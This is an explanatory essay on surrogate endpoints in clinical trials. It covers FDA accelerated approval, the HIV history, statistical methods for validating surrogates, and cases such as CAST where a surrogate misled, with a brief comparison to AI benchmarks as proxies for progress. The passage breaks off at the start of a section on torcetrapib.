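# Surrogate endpoints, accelerated drug approval and AI benchmarks as measures of progress

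## Surrogate endpoints and the accelerated approval pathway

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. In a cancer trial, for example, they may count how many tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts some surrogates as grounds for approving a drug. One of its procedures, accelerated approval, lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate while still studying whether the drug helps patients. The expected benefit has not always appeared. *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 accelerated approvals granted by the agency's drug centre as of June 30, 2025.

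The FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published official definitions of the main terms in their Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016). A biomarker is a measured feature of the body, such as blood pressure, that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. A clinical outcome is how a person feels, functions or survives, and includes events such as strokes. A surrogate endpoint, nearly always a biomarker, replaces a clinical outcome in a trial because there is reason to expect it to predict that outcome. If a company tests a new drug by how far it lowers LDL cholesterol rather than by how many heart attacks it prevents, LDL cholesterol is the surrogate endpoint. At a routine check-up, the same measurement is just a biomarker. Patients don't feel their cholesterol level, so the trial's value depends entirely on how well a change in LDL cholesterol predicts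 a change in heart attacks.

Researchers accept that dependence because surrogates allow shorter trials with fewer patients. If 20 of the 1,000 people in a year-long trial have a stroke, a comparison of strokes between drug and placebo depends on those 20 events, whereas a comparison of blood pressure can use measurements from all 1,000 people. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* makes a similar point about infections. Only a fraction of participants become severely ill in an acute disease such as COVID-19, and in HIV or hepatitis the illnesses and deaths build up over many years, but researchers can measure the virus in every participant. A trial that does so needs fewer people, less time and less money.

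Surrogate endpoints are sometimes the only ethical option. The working group's chapter *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) points out that, now that good blood pressure drugs exist, it would be unethical to give patients a placebo and count their strokes. Surrogates are also common. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) describes a public table, compiled by FDA staff, of the surrogates the agency accepts. It covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group.

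### The AIDS epidemic and the 1992 rules

In October 1988 the advocacy group ACT UP protested at the FDA's building in Rockville, Maryland, chanting that 42,000 people had died of AIDS. According to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the protesters wanted the agency to stop requiring placebo groups in trials of AIDS drugs and to release promising treatments far sooner. A week later the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses based on Phase 2 trials, the first controlled tests of whether a drug works, without waiting for the larger Phase 3 trials that normally follow.

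Patients then had one approved AIDS drug, AZT (zidovudine). Many had stopped benefiting from it and some had never tolerated it. The next candidate was didanosine (ddI), and the FDA's handling of it became the model for accelerated approval. David Kessler, then the agency's commissioner, described it in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994). The manufacturer, Bristol Myers, applied for approval in April 1991 with early-phase studies of 170 adults and 98 children. Such studies had no comparison group and provided little evidence of whether the drug worked. Better evidence was about a year away, from a trial that randomly assigned long-term AZT patients either to switch to ddI or to stay on AZT. The researchers let the FDA look early at one measurement, the patients' CD4 counts.

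CD4 cells are the white blood cells that HIV destroys, and doctors use their count to gauge the strength of the immune system. According to *TAG at 20 Part II*, a history by the activist organisation Treatment Action Group, the early look at the data showed that CD4 counts rose slightly in patients on ddI and kept falling in those on AZT. On that basis the FDA approved ddI in October 1991. The agency told the company that no clinical effect had yet been demonstrated, and that the drug would come off the market if the expected results did not appear. In April 1992 the company returned with persuasive evidence that patients did better on ddI, and the same data led the FDA to recommend a lower, safer dose.

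The agency turned this improvisation into general rules, published in December 1992 as *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval*. Some commenters on the draft thought the idea was unlawful. US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, and one commenter argued that relying on an unproven surrogate meant relying on "belief rather than evidence". Leber, who directed the agency's neuropharmacology division and was responsible for reviewing Alzheimer's drugs, also held that the rule was inconsistent with the governing statute, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent with FD&C Act*.

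The FDA replied that it had long approved drugs for high blood pressure and high cholesterol based on those measurements alone, and that companies would still have to prove the effect on the surrogate in well-controlled trials. This answers only part of the objection, because a rigorous trial can show that a drug raises CD4 counts without showing that higher counts keep people alive. The agency acknowledged that clinical trials had already provided very good evidence that lowering blood pressure helped. The new rules were for surrogates without such evidence, and the FDA's remedy was to make companies provide it after approval.

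### From CD4 counts to viral load

The CD4 count had correctly predicted ddI's effect, but confidence in it soon fell. *Surrogate endpoints*, a 1993 article, cites a large placebo-controlled trial of zidovudine in people with HIV who had no symptoms yet. The drug changed their CD4 counts but did not affect the progress of the disease or the number of deaths. By late 1994 Kessler was calling CD4 a weaker predictor than the agency would like. He also described a meeting with AIDS activists, whose movement had scaled the walls of the FDA building a few years earlier. They urged him not to approve HIV drugs too quickly. They still wanted early access, but they had found that it left patients and doctors without basic information, such as when to switch from one drug to another.

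Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material (RNA) in the blood, later became a better surrogate than the CD4 count. It measures a drug's effect more directly, since HIV drugs act on the virus and the immune system recovers as a consequence, and a potent drug lowers it within days. These advantages did not prove that lowering viral load helped patients, so scientists from companies, universities and government pooled data from many trials, with more than 5,000 patients in all. The FDA's guidance to companies, *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements*, reports that patients whose viral load fell early in treatment had a lower risk of illness and death. This held across drug regimens, for patients who had and had not taken HIV drugs before, and at high and low starting CD4 counts.

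In July 1997 the agency took these findings to its outside advisers, who agreed that viral load could support both kinds of approval. A reduction over about 24 weeks would be enough for accelerated approval, while regular approval would require suppression for at least 48 weeks. The shorter measurement had become a surrogate for the longer one, and companies no longer had to wait for deaths and infections to accumulate. Those events had become so much rarer with the wide use of effective drug combinations that the FDA considered trials that counted them no longer feasible for every new drug. The agency replaced the two-stage scheme in *Human Immunodeficiency Virus-1 Infection* (2015) and now encourages companies to seek regular approval of HIV drugs based on viral load from the outset, as RAPS's *FDA finalizes HIV drug development guidance* reported.

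Viral load is rightly the usual example of a surrogate that worked. HIV causes the disease, the pooled trials tied reductions in viral load to fewer deaths, and HIV-related illness declined once doctors began treating patients to suppress the virus. But *The VACS Index Accurately Predicts Mortality and Treatment Response*, a 2014 study, notes that people on modern therapy mostly fall ill with conditions other than AIDS, and that neither viral load nor the CD4 count tracks most of those conditions. It also cites meta-analyses in which the two markers predicted AIDS and death unreliably among people already on combination therapy. A drug company can still use viral load to show that a new drug suppresses HIV, but a doctor choosing between two regimens that both suppress it will learn much less from viral load about which patient will live longer.

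### The steps of accelerated approval

HIV drugs have largely left the accelerated pathway, and cancer drugs now dominate it. On November 5, 2026, the FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval to Rybrevant Faspro, an antibody drug, for adults with a type of head and neck cancer that had returned or spread and then worsened despite platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy. The pathway's steps have changed little since the agency set them out in 1992, and Congress wrote the pathway into statute in 2012.

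1. The condition must be serious or life-threatening, and the drug must offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatment. The FDA weighs such things as survival, daily functioning and the chance that the disease will get worse if nobody treats it. In this case the approved alternatives shrink tumours in around 20% of patients or fewer.

2. The FDA must judge the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, drawing on epidemiology, experience with other treatments and the biology of the disease. Some approvals rest instead on an early clinical outcome short of survival. One commenter in 1992 wanted fixed criteria, among them that patients whose surrogate improves should be seen to get better. The agency refused, because the first effective drug for a disease could never pass: until it exists, nobody can have observed such an improvement. It conceded that the decision is "inevitably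 a matter of judgment". For Rybrevant Faspro it accepted the share of patients whose tumours shrank or disappeared, and how long that lasted.

3. If well-controlled evidence establishes the effect on the surrogate, the FDA approves the drug. Doctors can then prescribe it like any other, and the agency's position in 1992 was that insurers should treat it as an approved product and not as an experiment. The trial behind Rybrevant Faspro had 102 patients, of whom 42% responded, or about 43 people. In 56% of those, about 24 people, the response lasted six months or longer.

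4. The company must run a confirmatory trial, a later trial meant to show whether the drug helps patients. The FDA has required such studies here because it is not yet confirmed that shrinking these tumours improves long-term outcomes. In 1992 the agency expected confirmatory trials to be under way usually by the time of approval. Since 2022 it has had the power to insist on it, as Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* notes.

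5. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one and the special conditions lapse. If it does not, the agency can withdraw the approval by a faster procedure than usual. It can also do so when a company fails to pursue the trial with due diligence or promotes the drug misleadingly.

The first three steps depend very little on knowing whether patients live longer or feel better. The company is supposed to find that out in the fourth step, when the drug is already on sale. This arrangement drew criticism in 2021, when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed a protein called amyloid from the brain.

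Regular approval, which the FDA calls traditional approval, requires substantial evidence of benefit before the drug goes on sale, typically from at least two trials. It may still rest on a surrogate. The FDA classifies surrogates by the strength of the evidence for them. A candidate surrogate is still under study and cannot support approval. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to be validated, and it can support accelerated approval. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure or viral load, has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence, usually from several randomised trials, that changing it brings a particular benefit. A company that relies on a validated surrogate does not have to run a confirmatory trial.

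A surrogate's status can rise, as viral load's did, and Agyeman and colleagues explain that the FDA will also revise its table if new science undermines an entry. But a surrogate is validated only for a stated use. In 1992 the FDA observed that lower blood pressure had predicted fewer strokes better than it predicted less coronary disease, and that the case for lowering cholesterol was clearer for coronary disease than for survival. It added that a surrogate could be persuasive in patients with a short time to live but much less so at an earlier stage of the same disease.

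### The parallel with AI benchmarks

People who build and study AI systems also rely on quick, cheap measurements. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models, and testers can often run a new model through one in hours or days. Some people now treat rising scores as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, an effect that is harder to observe and takes much longer to see. Used this way, the scores have the same role that CD4 counts had in 1991. As the FDA did with ddI, people relying on them have to judge how likely a gain on the measurement is to mean a gain in what it stands for, and decide who will check.

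## How a surrogate is tested against patient outcomes

The pooled HIV trials showed that patients whose viral load fell early in treatment were less likely to become ill or die. Statisticians call this kind of link between patients' surrogate results and their own outcomes individual-level association, and doctors can use it to judge how a patient is doing. A regulator considering a new drug needs to know whether a drug that improves the surrogate more than the old treatment does will also improve the outcome more. That is a question of trial-level association, the link across trials between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome. A surrogate can have a strong individual-level association and almost no trial-level association, and the early statistical tests could not detect this because they used one trial at a time.

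### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. Let T be the true outcome, such as survival time, S the surrogate, and Z the treatment, with Z = 0 for the control group and Z = 1 for the new drug. Prentice defined S as a surrogate for T if testing whether the drug affects S is also a valid way to test whether it affects T. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so researchers use four conditions that they can examine in a single trial. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) states these conditions using f(T) for the distribution of outcomes among all patients and f(T | S) for the distribution among patients with a given surrogate result.

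1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate is related to the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, treatment tells nothing more about the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The fourth condition contains the main idea. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes. If blood pressure is a perfect surrogate, patients with the same blood pressure should have the same risk of stroke whether they took the drug or the placebo. A lower risk in the drug group would mean the drug also helps in some way other than lowering blood pressure, and a higher risk would mean it also does some harm that doesn't show up in blood pressure.

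In practice the conditions are nearly unusable. The second requires a trial that has already shown an effect on the outcome, and anyone who has such a trial no longer needs the surrogate to judge that drug. The fourth requires researchers to show that a difference is exactly zero, but they may fail to find a difference only because the trial was too small. The conditions are also equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no results. For measurements that follow a bell curve, *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) proved that a surrogate meets the definition in a single trial only if it correlates perfectly with the outcome after adjustment for treatment. Prentice seems to have intended something this strict. The paper quotes a later remark that the framework was meant to show that an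 early surrogate conveys direct information about a treatment's effect on a later outcome "only in very special circumstances".

### The proportion explained

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues turned the fourth condition into an estimate. Their method uses two regressions. The first estimates β, the effect of treatment on the outcome. The second adds the surrogate as a predictor and estimates βₛ, the effect of treatment that is left over. The proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate is then

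PE = 1 − βₛ/β

PE is 1, or 100%, when the surrogate accounts for all of the effect (βₛ is zero), and 0 when it accounts for none of it (βₛ equals β).

However, PE can exceed 1, so it isn't really a proportion. Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer that compared a two-drug chemotherapy with the same two drugs plus a third. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival time, both on a logarithmic scale. The third drug's effect on survival was β = 0.149, or survival times about 16% longer. After adjustment for time to progression, the effect was βₛ = −0.051. PE was therefore 1.34, or 134% of the third drug's effect on survival.

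That happened because the sign of the treatment effect reversed after the adjustment. PE also has β in the denominator, and β is often small and uncertain in the trials where people want a surrogate. In a trial of interferon for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision, the researchers asked whether vision at six months could stand in for vision at one year. PE was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 1.41, so the six-month measurement could have explained anywhere from none to all of the effect.

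### Comparing treatment effects across trials

In the ovarian cancer trials, the effect on survival was about 0.65 times the effect on time to progression. That ratio may not hold for the next drug, and a single ratio doesn't show how much it varies from one treatment to another. To estimate this variation, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a two-stage method that uses data from many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

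The first stage estimates the treatment's effects in each trial separately. For patient j in trial i:

Sᵢⱼ = aᵢ + αᵢZᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ = bᵢ + βᵢZᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ

The terms aᵢ and bᵢ are the average surrogate result and the average outcome in the trial's control group. The treatment's effect on the surrogate is αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome is βᵢ. The terms eᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ are the differences between a patient's surrogate result and outcome and the averages for their group. The squared correlation between eᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ is the individual-level R². It is close to 1 if patients who do better than their group on the surrogate nearly always do better on the outcome too.

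The second stage treats each trial as a single point and fits a line through the points:

βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + vᵢ

The slope λ₁ gives the extra effect on the outcome that goes with each extra unit of effect on the surrogate, λ₀ is the effect on the outcome that the line predicts for a treatment with no effect on the surrogate, and vᵢ is the part of trial i's result that the line misses. (A fuller version adds the control group's average, aᵢ, as a second predictor.) The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for:

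R² = 1 − variance of vᵢ / variance of βᵢ

At 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. At 0, it is no help at all.

A table in Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* lists the first-stage results for ten trials of chemotherapy in advanced colorectal cancer. The surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and the outcome is overall survival, the time until death from any cause. The table gives the effects as hazard ratios, which compare the rates of events in two groups. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for overall survival means patients on the new treatment died at a rate 20% lower than the control group's.

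| Patients | Hazard ratio for progression-free survival | Hazard ratio for overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 422 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 271 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 185 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 206 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 489 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 490 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 309 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 434 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 135 | 1.14 | 1.02 |

The two columns move together. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, fitted a line to the logarithms of these ratios and found a correlation of 0.99 (R² about 0.98). But the trial in the top row, which had 148 patients, is far from all the others and strongly influences the line. When the researchers left it out, the correlation fell to 0.74 (R² about 0.55). They looked for a fault in that trial, found none, and kept it in. Keeping it or leaving it out is defensible, but a reader who saw only the R²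 of 0.98 would not know how much it depended on one trial.

### The surrogate threshold effect

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a more practical number than R², the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. A company can use it to judge how well its drug must do, which it can't judge from an R² of 0.98 or 0.55. To find this threshold, researchers draw the second-stage line and add a 95% prediction band, the range in which a new trial's effect on the outcome should fall. The threshold is where the whole band first lies on the side of benefit. A low R² or a small set of trials widens the band, so the drug needs a larger effect on the surrogate.

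In early colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues' 2008 analysis used ten trials with 10,255 patients. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The fitted line was

log HR(overall survival) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log HR(disease-free survival)

where HR is the hazard ratio. If a new treatment has a hazard ratio of 0.80 for disease-free survival, the line predicts about 0.82 for overall survival. The threshold was 0.93, so a 7% reduction in the rate of recurrence or death was enough to predict some survival benefit.

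That calculation assumes that the new trial has measured the drug's effect on the surrogate perfectly. Since no trial does, Buyse and colleagues would require the drug's whole confidence interval to be below 0.93. For example, a hypothetical drug with a hazard ratio of 0.86 and an interval from 0.77 to 0.96 would have a statistically significant effect on disease-free survival but wouldn't meet the threshold.

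In advanced disease the threshold was 0.86 with all ten trials and 0.77 without the outlier. Seven of the trials in the table have a hazard ratio for progression-free survival below 0.86, but only four have one below 0.77. Comparing the trials with each threshold is a more useful way to see the outlier's influence than the change in R², because it shows which drugs would pass or fail. Both thresholds are still lenient, because a drug can pass if it is likely to extend survival at all, even by a few days.

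### Two surrogates in breast cancer

Some patients with operable breast cancer receive drugs to shrink the tumour before surgery. If pathologists then find no invasive cancer in the removed tissue, the patient has had a pathological complete response. This is an attractive surrogate because the result is available within months, whereas a relapse may take years to appear.

Cortazar and colleagues pooled 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients to test complete response as a surrogate for event-free survival, which counts such events as relapse and death. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes the individual-level association as very strong. Patients with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44 compared with those without one, so their rate of relapse or death was less than half as high. This association does not establish that a drug which produces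 more complete responses will prevent more relapses. The trial-level R² was only 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25, so knowing how much a treatment had raised the rate of complete response gave almost no information about how much it had improved event-free survival.

The two results are compatible. A complete response may partly identify patients whose cancer was always going to respond well. Doctors may also treat patients who don't have a complete response more aggressively after surgery, which can hide a difference between the original treatments.

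The analysis drew a lot of criticism because it included only twelve trials, the treatments they compared were very different, and the patients had several molecular types of breast cancer that might behave differently. These are fair reasons to doubt that the true R² is 0.03, and complete response might still be a good surrogate for one type of drug in one type of tumour. Some critics also argued that the individual-level association was enough by itself. Buyse and colleagues rightly reject this, because however strong that association is, it can't show what happens when a drug changes the response rate. Targeted Oncology's *Rethinking Rectal Cancer End Points* (2025) reports a similar result from a larger meta-analysis, which covered 25 randomised trials and nearly 12,000 patients with rectal cancer and found no trial-level link between complete response and long-term survival.

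The FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer as grounds for accelerated approval but not for regular approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position ambiguous, since nobody has demonstrated the trial-level association, but they find it clinically tenable. The result is still useful to doctors because it helps them decide which patients need more treatment after surgery.

Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive early breast cancer, in which the tumour cells carry large amounts of a growth-promoting protein called HER2. The same statisticians analysed eight trials of HER2-targeted treatment after surgery, with 21,480 patients in total. Among individual patients, the correlation between disease-free and overall survival was 0.90. The trial-level R² was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.00.

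It took about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so a trial that uses disease-free survival might finish in half the time. However, the researchers left one outlying trial out of the calculation, the opposite of what they had done in advanced colorectal cancer. The trials also all tested anti-HER2 treatment, so the result is much better evidence about new anti-HER2 drugs than about drugs that work in other ways.

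### What the method needs

The test first needs many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The treatments must also differ in how well they work. If every drug has about the same effect, the points in the second stage cluster together and show no trend to fit a line to. When treatment effects varied little between trials in the 2000 paper's simulations, the fitting procedure reached a solution in 98% of attempts with 50 trials but in only 44% with ten.

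Researchers with too few trials sometimes divide them into smaller units, such as hospitals or individual doctors, and the choice of unit can change the result. *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) used five schizophrenia trials to test whether a 30-item symptom scale could replace a doctor's overall impression of the patient's improvement. One version of the analysis gave an R² of about 0.96 with the trials as units, but about 0.59 with the 176 doctors as units. The researchers gave more weight to the lower figure, because a line through only five points can seem to fit far better than it should, and concluded that the scale was not a promising surrogate.

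The second requirement is data on every patient, not only each trial's published averages. Researchers can't properly calculate the individual-level association within a trial without such data. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* lists other advantages: researchers can check the randomisation and the consistency of the records, adjust for differences between patients, and try other definitions of the endpoint. Patient data also help them account for chance errors. Both estimates in a trial come from the same patients, so a drug can look good on both the surrogate and the outcome by chance. Burzykowski warns that this can distort the R², especially when events are rare, unless researchers correct for it.

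Patient-level data from many trials is hard to get, because companies and research groups have to agree to share it. *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Advanced Solid Tumors* (Ciani, Cantrell, Davis and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 31 meta-analyses. The 18 that relied on published averages included a median of 39 trials, while the 13 with patient-level data included a median of four. None of these 13 reported a systematic search for trials, so it is hard to know which ones they missed.

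New surrogates take the longest to validate because few finished trials have measured them. A leading candidate in cancer is circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA), fragments of a tumour's genetic material in the blood. Validation has barely begun in the settings where ctDNA would matter most, according to BioCentury's *Surrogate endpoints based on ctDNA will require standards, specificity* (2026).

Even a well-studied surrogate has been tested only with past treatments. Burzykowski calls applying those results to a drug with a new mechanism a "leap of faith", which needs biological as well as statistical arguments. The relationship between a surrogate and patient outcomes can also weaken as other treatments improve, as it did in advanced colorectal cancer.

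### How high R² should be

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of treatments for the country's health system, has set numerical limits for the correlation R rather than R². According to Ciani and colleagues, IQWiG calls a correlation high if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, low if the upper end is at most 0.7, and medium otherwise. These limits correspond to R² values of about 0.72 and 0.49.

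The rule is strict because a high rating depends on the lower end of the interval, not the best estimate. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer is one of the best surrogates in cancer, with an R² of 0.85. But the lower end of its interval is 0.67, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82, so IQWiG's limits would make the correlation only medium. The correlation for progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer would count as high with all ten trials included and as medium without the outlier.

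Molenberghs and colleagues argue against any fixed cut-off because the decision will always involve clinical judgement. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, also think context matters, and present the surrogate threshold effect as an alternative to a cut-off. They report that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence asks companies to quantify the relationship between surrogate and outcome and to explore the uncertainty in it.

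Patients with little time left may reasonably accept a weaker surrogate, so there is a good case for flexibility. But without a limit set in advance, a company can always argue that its own surrogate is good enough. The threshold effect avoids part of this problem by giving a definite pass mark for each surrogate, although someone still has to decide which trials go into the calculation.

Other scoring systems use more than the correlation, and their ratings of the same evidence can differ. Ciani and colleagues applied three of them to progression-free survival and a related endpoint, time to progression. Under IQWiG's system, only progression-free survival in metastatic colorectal and ovarian cancer treated with chemotherapy had acceptable evidence. Those same studies scored lower under a second system, the Biomarker-Surrogacy Evaluation Schema, because their trials covered too narrow a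 range of treatments and patients.

*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) presents a newer scoring system for colorectal cancer. It awards up to eight points for the trial-level association and only two for the individual-level one, with further points for factors such as the number of trials and consistent definitions. The paper grades 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival. Only disease-free survival, in cancer that had not spread to distant organs, consistently had high-quality evidence, with a median R² of 0.92. In metastatic disease, the median was 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. One success out of 12 is a poor result for one of the cancers most studied for this purpose.

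### How many surrogates have passed

For surrogates used to approve drugs, the most common finding is that nobody has done the test or published it. In *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points*, Kim and Prasad searched for studies linking survival to the surrogates the FDA had used to approve cancer drugs. ecancer reports that they found no formal analysis for 14 of the drugs with accelerated approval (56%) and 11 of those with regular approval (37%). The most rigorous analysis existed for 15 of the drugs with regular approval and showed a strong correlation with survival for three.

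The figures for regular approval are the more worrying ones, since there may be no confirmatory trial to correct a mistake.

The FDA also accepts familiar surrogates in cancers where they have no track record. Chen, Haslam and Prasad counted about 194 approvals of cancer drugs on surrogates between 1992 and 2019 in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*. In about a third of them, the agency was using the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. Of those 64 approvals, only four rested on a surrogate with a relatively strong correlation with meaningful outcomes, according to the Lown Institute's *Cancer drug approvals with new surrogate endpoints are common and concerning*. Prasad is an author of both surveys, so they are not fully independent. But Gyawali and co-authors (2020) examined the cancer surrogates in the FDA's public table and also found that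 the strength of correlation varied widely. They singled out disease-free survival in HER2-positive early breast cancer as an exception because its correlation was strong.

Surrogates used outside cancer have been tested no more thoroughly. Joshua Wallach of Emory University led a review of 37 surrogates that the FDA's table lists for 32 chronic diseases. The team looked for meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared treatment effects on the surrogate with those on the outcome. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reported that they found none for 59% of the surrogates. Few of the meta-analyses they did find contained strong evidence of an association.

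A surrogate may be good even if no meta-analysis has tested it. Some diseases are too rare, or have too few effective drugs, to provide enough trials for a meta-analysis, and the FDA can rely on biological evidence that these surveys don't include. The cancer surveys also mostly test surrogates against overall survival. A drug that delays tumour growth might spare patients pain without extending their lives, but a trial has to measure pain to show that benefit.

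## Why a surrogate can mislead, and why it can get worse with use

To judge whether a surrogate with a high trial-level R² will work for the next drug, researchers also need to know how the drug, the surrogate and the outcome are causally connected. Ideally, the drug improves the outcome by changing the surrogate and affects the outcome in no other way. In their 2022 review, Buyse and colleagues describe three departures from this ideal. In any of them, the surrogate may predict which patients will live longest without predicting which drugs will help.

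### Three causal routes to failure

A drug can do harm that doesn't affect the surrogate. A cancer drug might shrink tumours, which extends life, and also damage the heart, which shortens it. If every drug of its type damages the heart about equally, the ones that shrink tumours most will still extend life most, so the surrogate remains useful for comparing them. But if the drugs that shrink tumours most are also the most toxic, the extra harm can cancel out the extra benefit.

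The surrogate and the outcome can also have a common cause. Suppose half of patients have a slow-growing cancer and half have a fast-growing one. Of those with the slow-growing kind, 80% respond to treatment and 80% are alive after five years, while for the others both figures are 20%. Suppose also that responding to treatment does not improve survival. After five years, 68% of responders will still be alive, against 32% of other patients, because most responders have the slow-growing kind. A new drug could raise the response rate in such patients from 50% to 70% without improving survival. Researchers can adjust for the speed of growth if they have measured it, but not for common causes they don't know about.

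Finally, doctors may choose later treatment according to the surrogate. Suppose one drug clears the tumour in 60% of patients and another in 40%, and clearing it prevents deaths. If doctors give the remaining patients a second treatment that works just as well, survival will be the same in both groups. The trial-level association disappears even though the surrogate is a cause of survival. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important of the three routes, and expect it to matter most for markers that doctors measure repeatedly, such as ctDNA. This route is also the least worrying for patients. The first drug was better because fewer people needed the second treatment, but a comparison of survival alone would not show that.

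### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a drug improves the surrogate and makes patients worse off. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines this "surrogate paradox" as a case where the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate result is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment's overall effect on the outcome is harmful.

A simple linear model shows how all three can be true. Score everything so that higher is better. Let α be the drug's effect on the surrogate, γ the effect of the surrogate on the outcome, and δ the drug's effect on the outcome by all other routes. The drug's total effect on the outcome is then

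β = γα + δ

If α and γ are both positive, the paradox occurs when δ is negative and larger in size than γα. For example, a drug might prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by lowering blood pressure and cause 15 by damaging the liver.

If the surrogate and the outcome are linked only by a common cause, any direct harm, however small, produces the paradox. The true γ is then zero, even though patients with better surrogate results still do better. The usual statistical tests of a surrogate can't fully exclude this risk, because each new drug has its own δ.

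### CAST and irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. People with more of these beats are more likely to die of heart disease, so cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats prevented sudden deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, reports that the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. The investigators checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved on the drug in every patient they compared.

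The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and five on placebo.

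If the extra beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have made no difference. The excess deaths mean that the drugs also did direct harm. Fainting, angina and the need for a pacemaker were about as common with the drugs as with placebo, so a trial that counted only non-fatal events could have missed this harm.

The investigators couldn't explain how the drugs killed people. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply, at a time when few patients had their arteries reopened or bypassed. Both reviews argue that cardiologists then applied CAST's result too widely by avoiding flecainide in people with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not included. CAST is weak evidence about those people, but without a trial in them, doctors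 also have little evidence that the drug is safe.

### Torcetrapib and cholesterol

People with more HDL, or "good," cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood. Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib.

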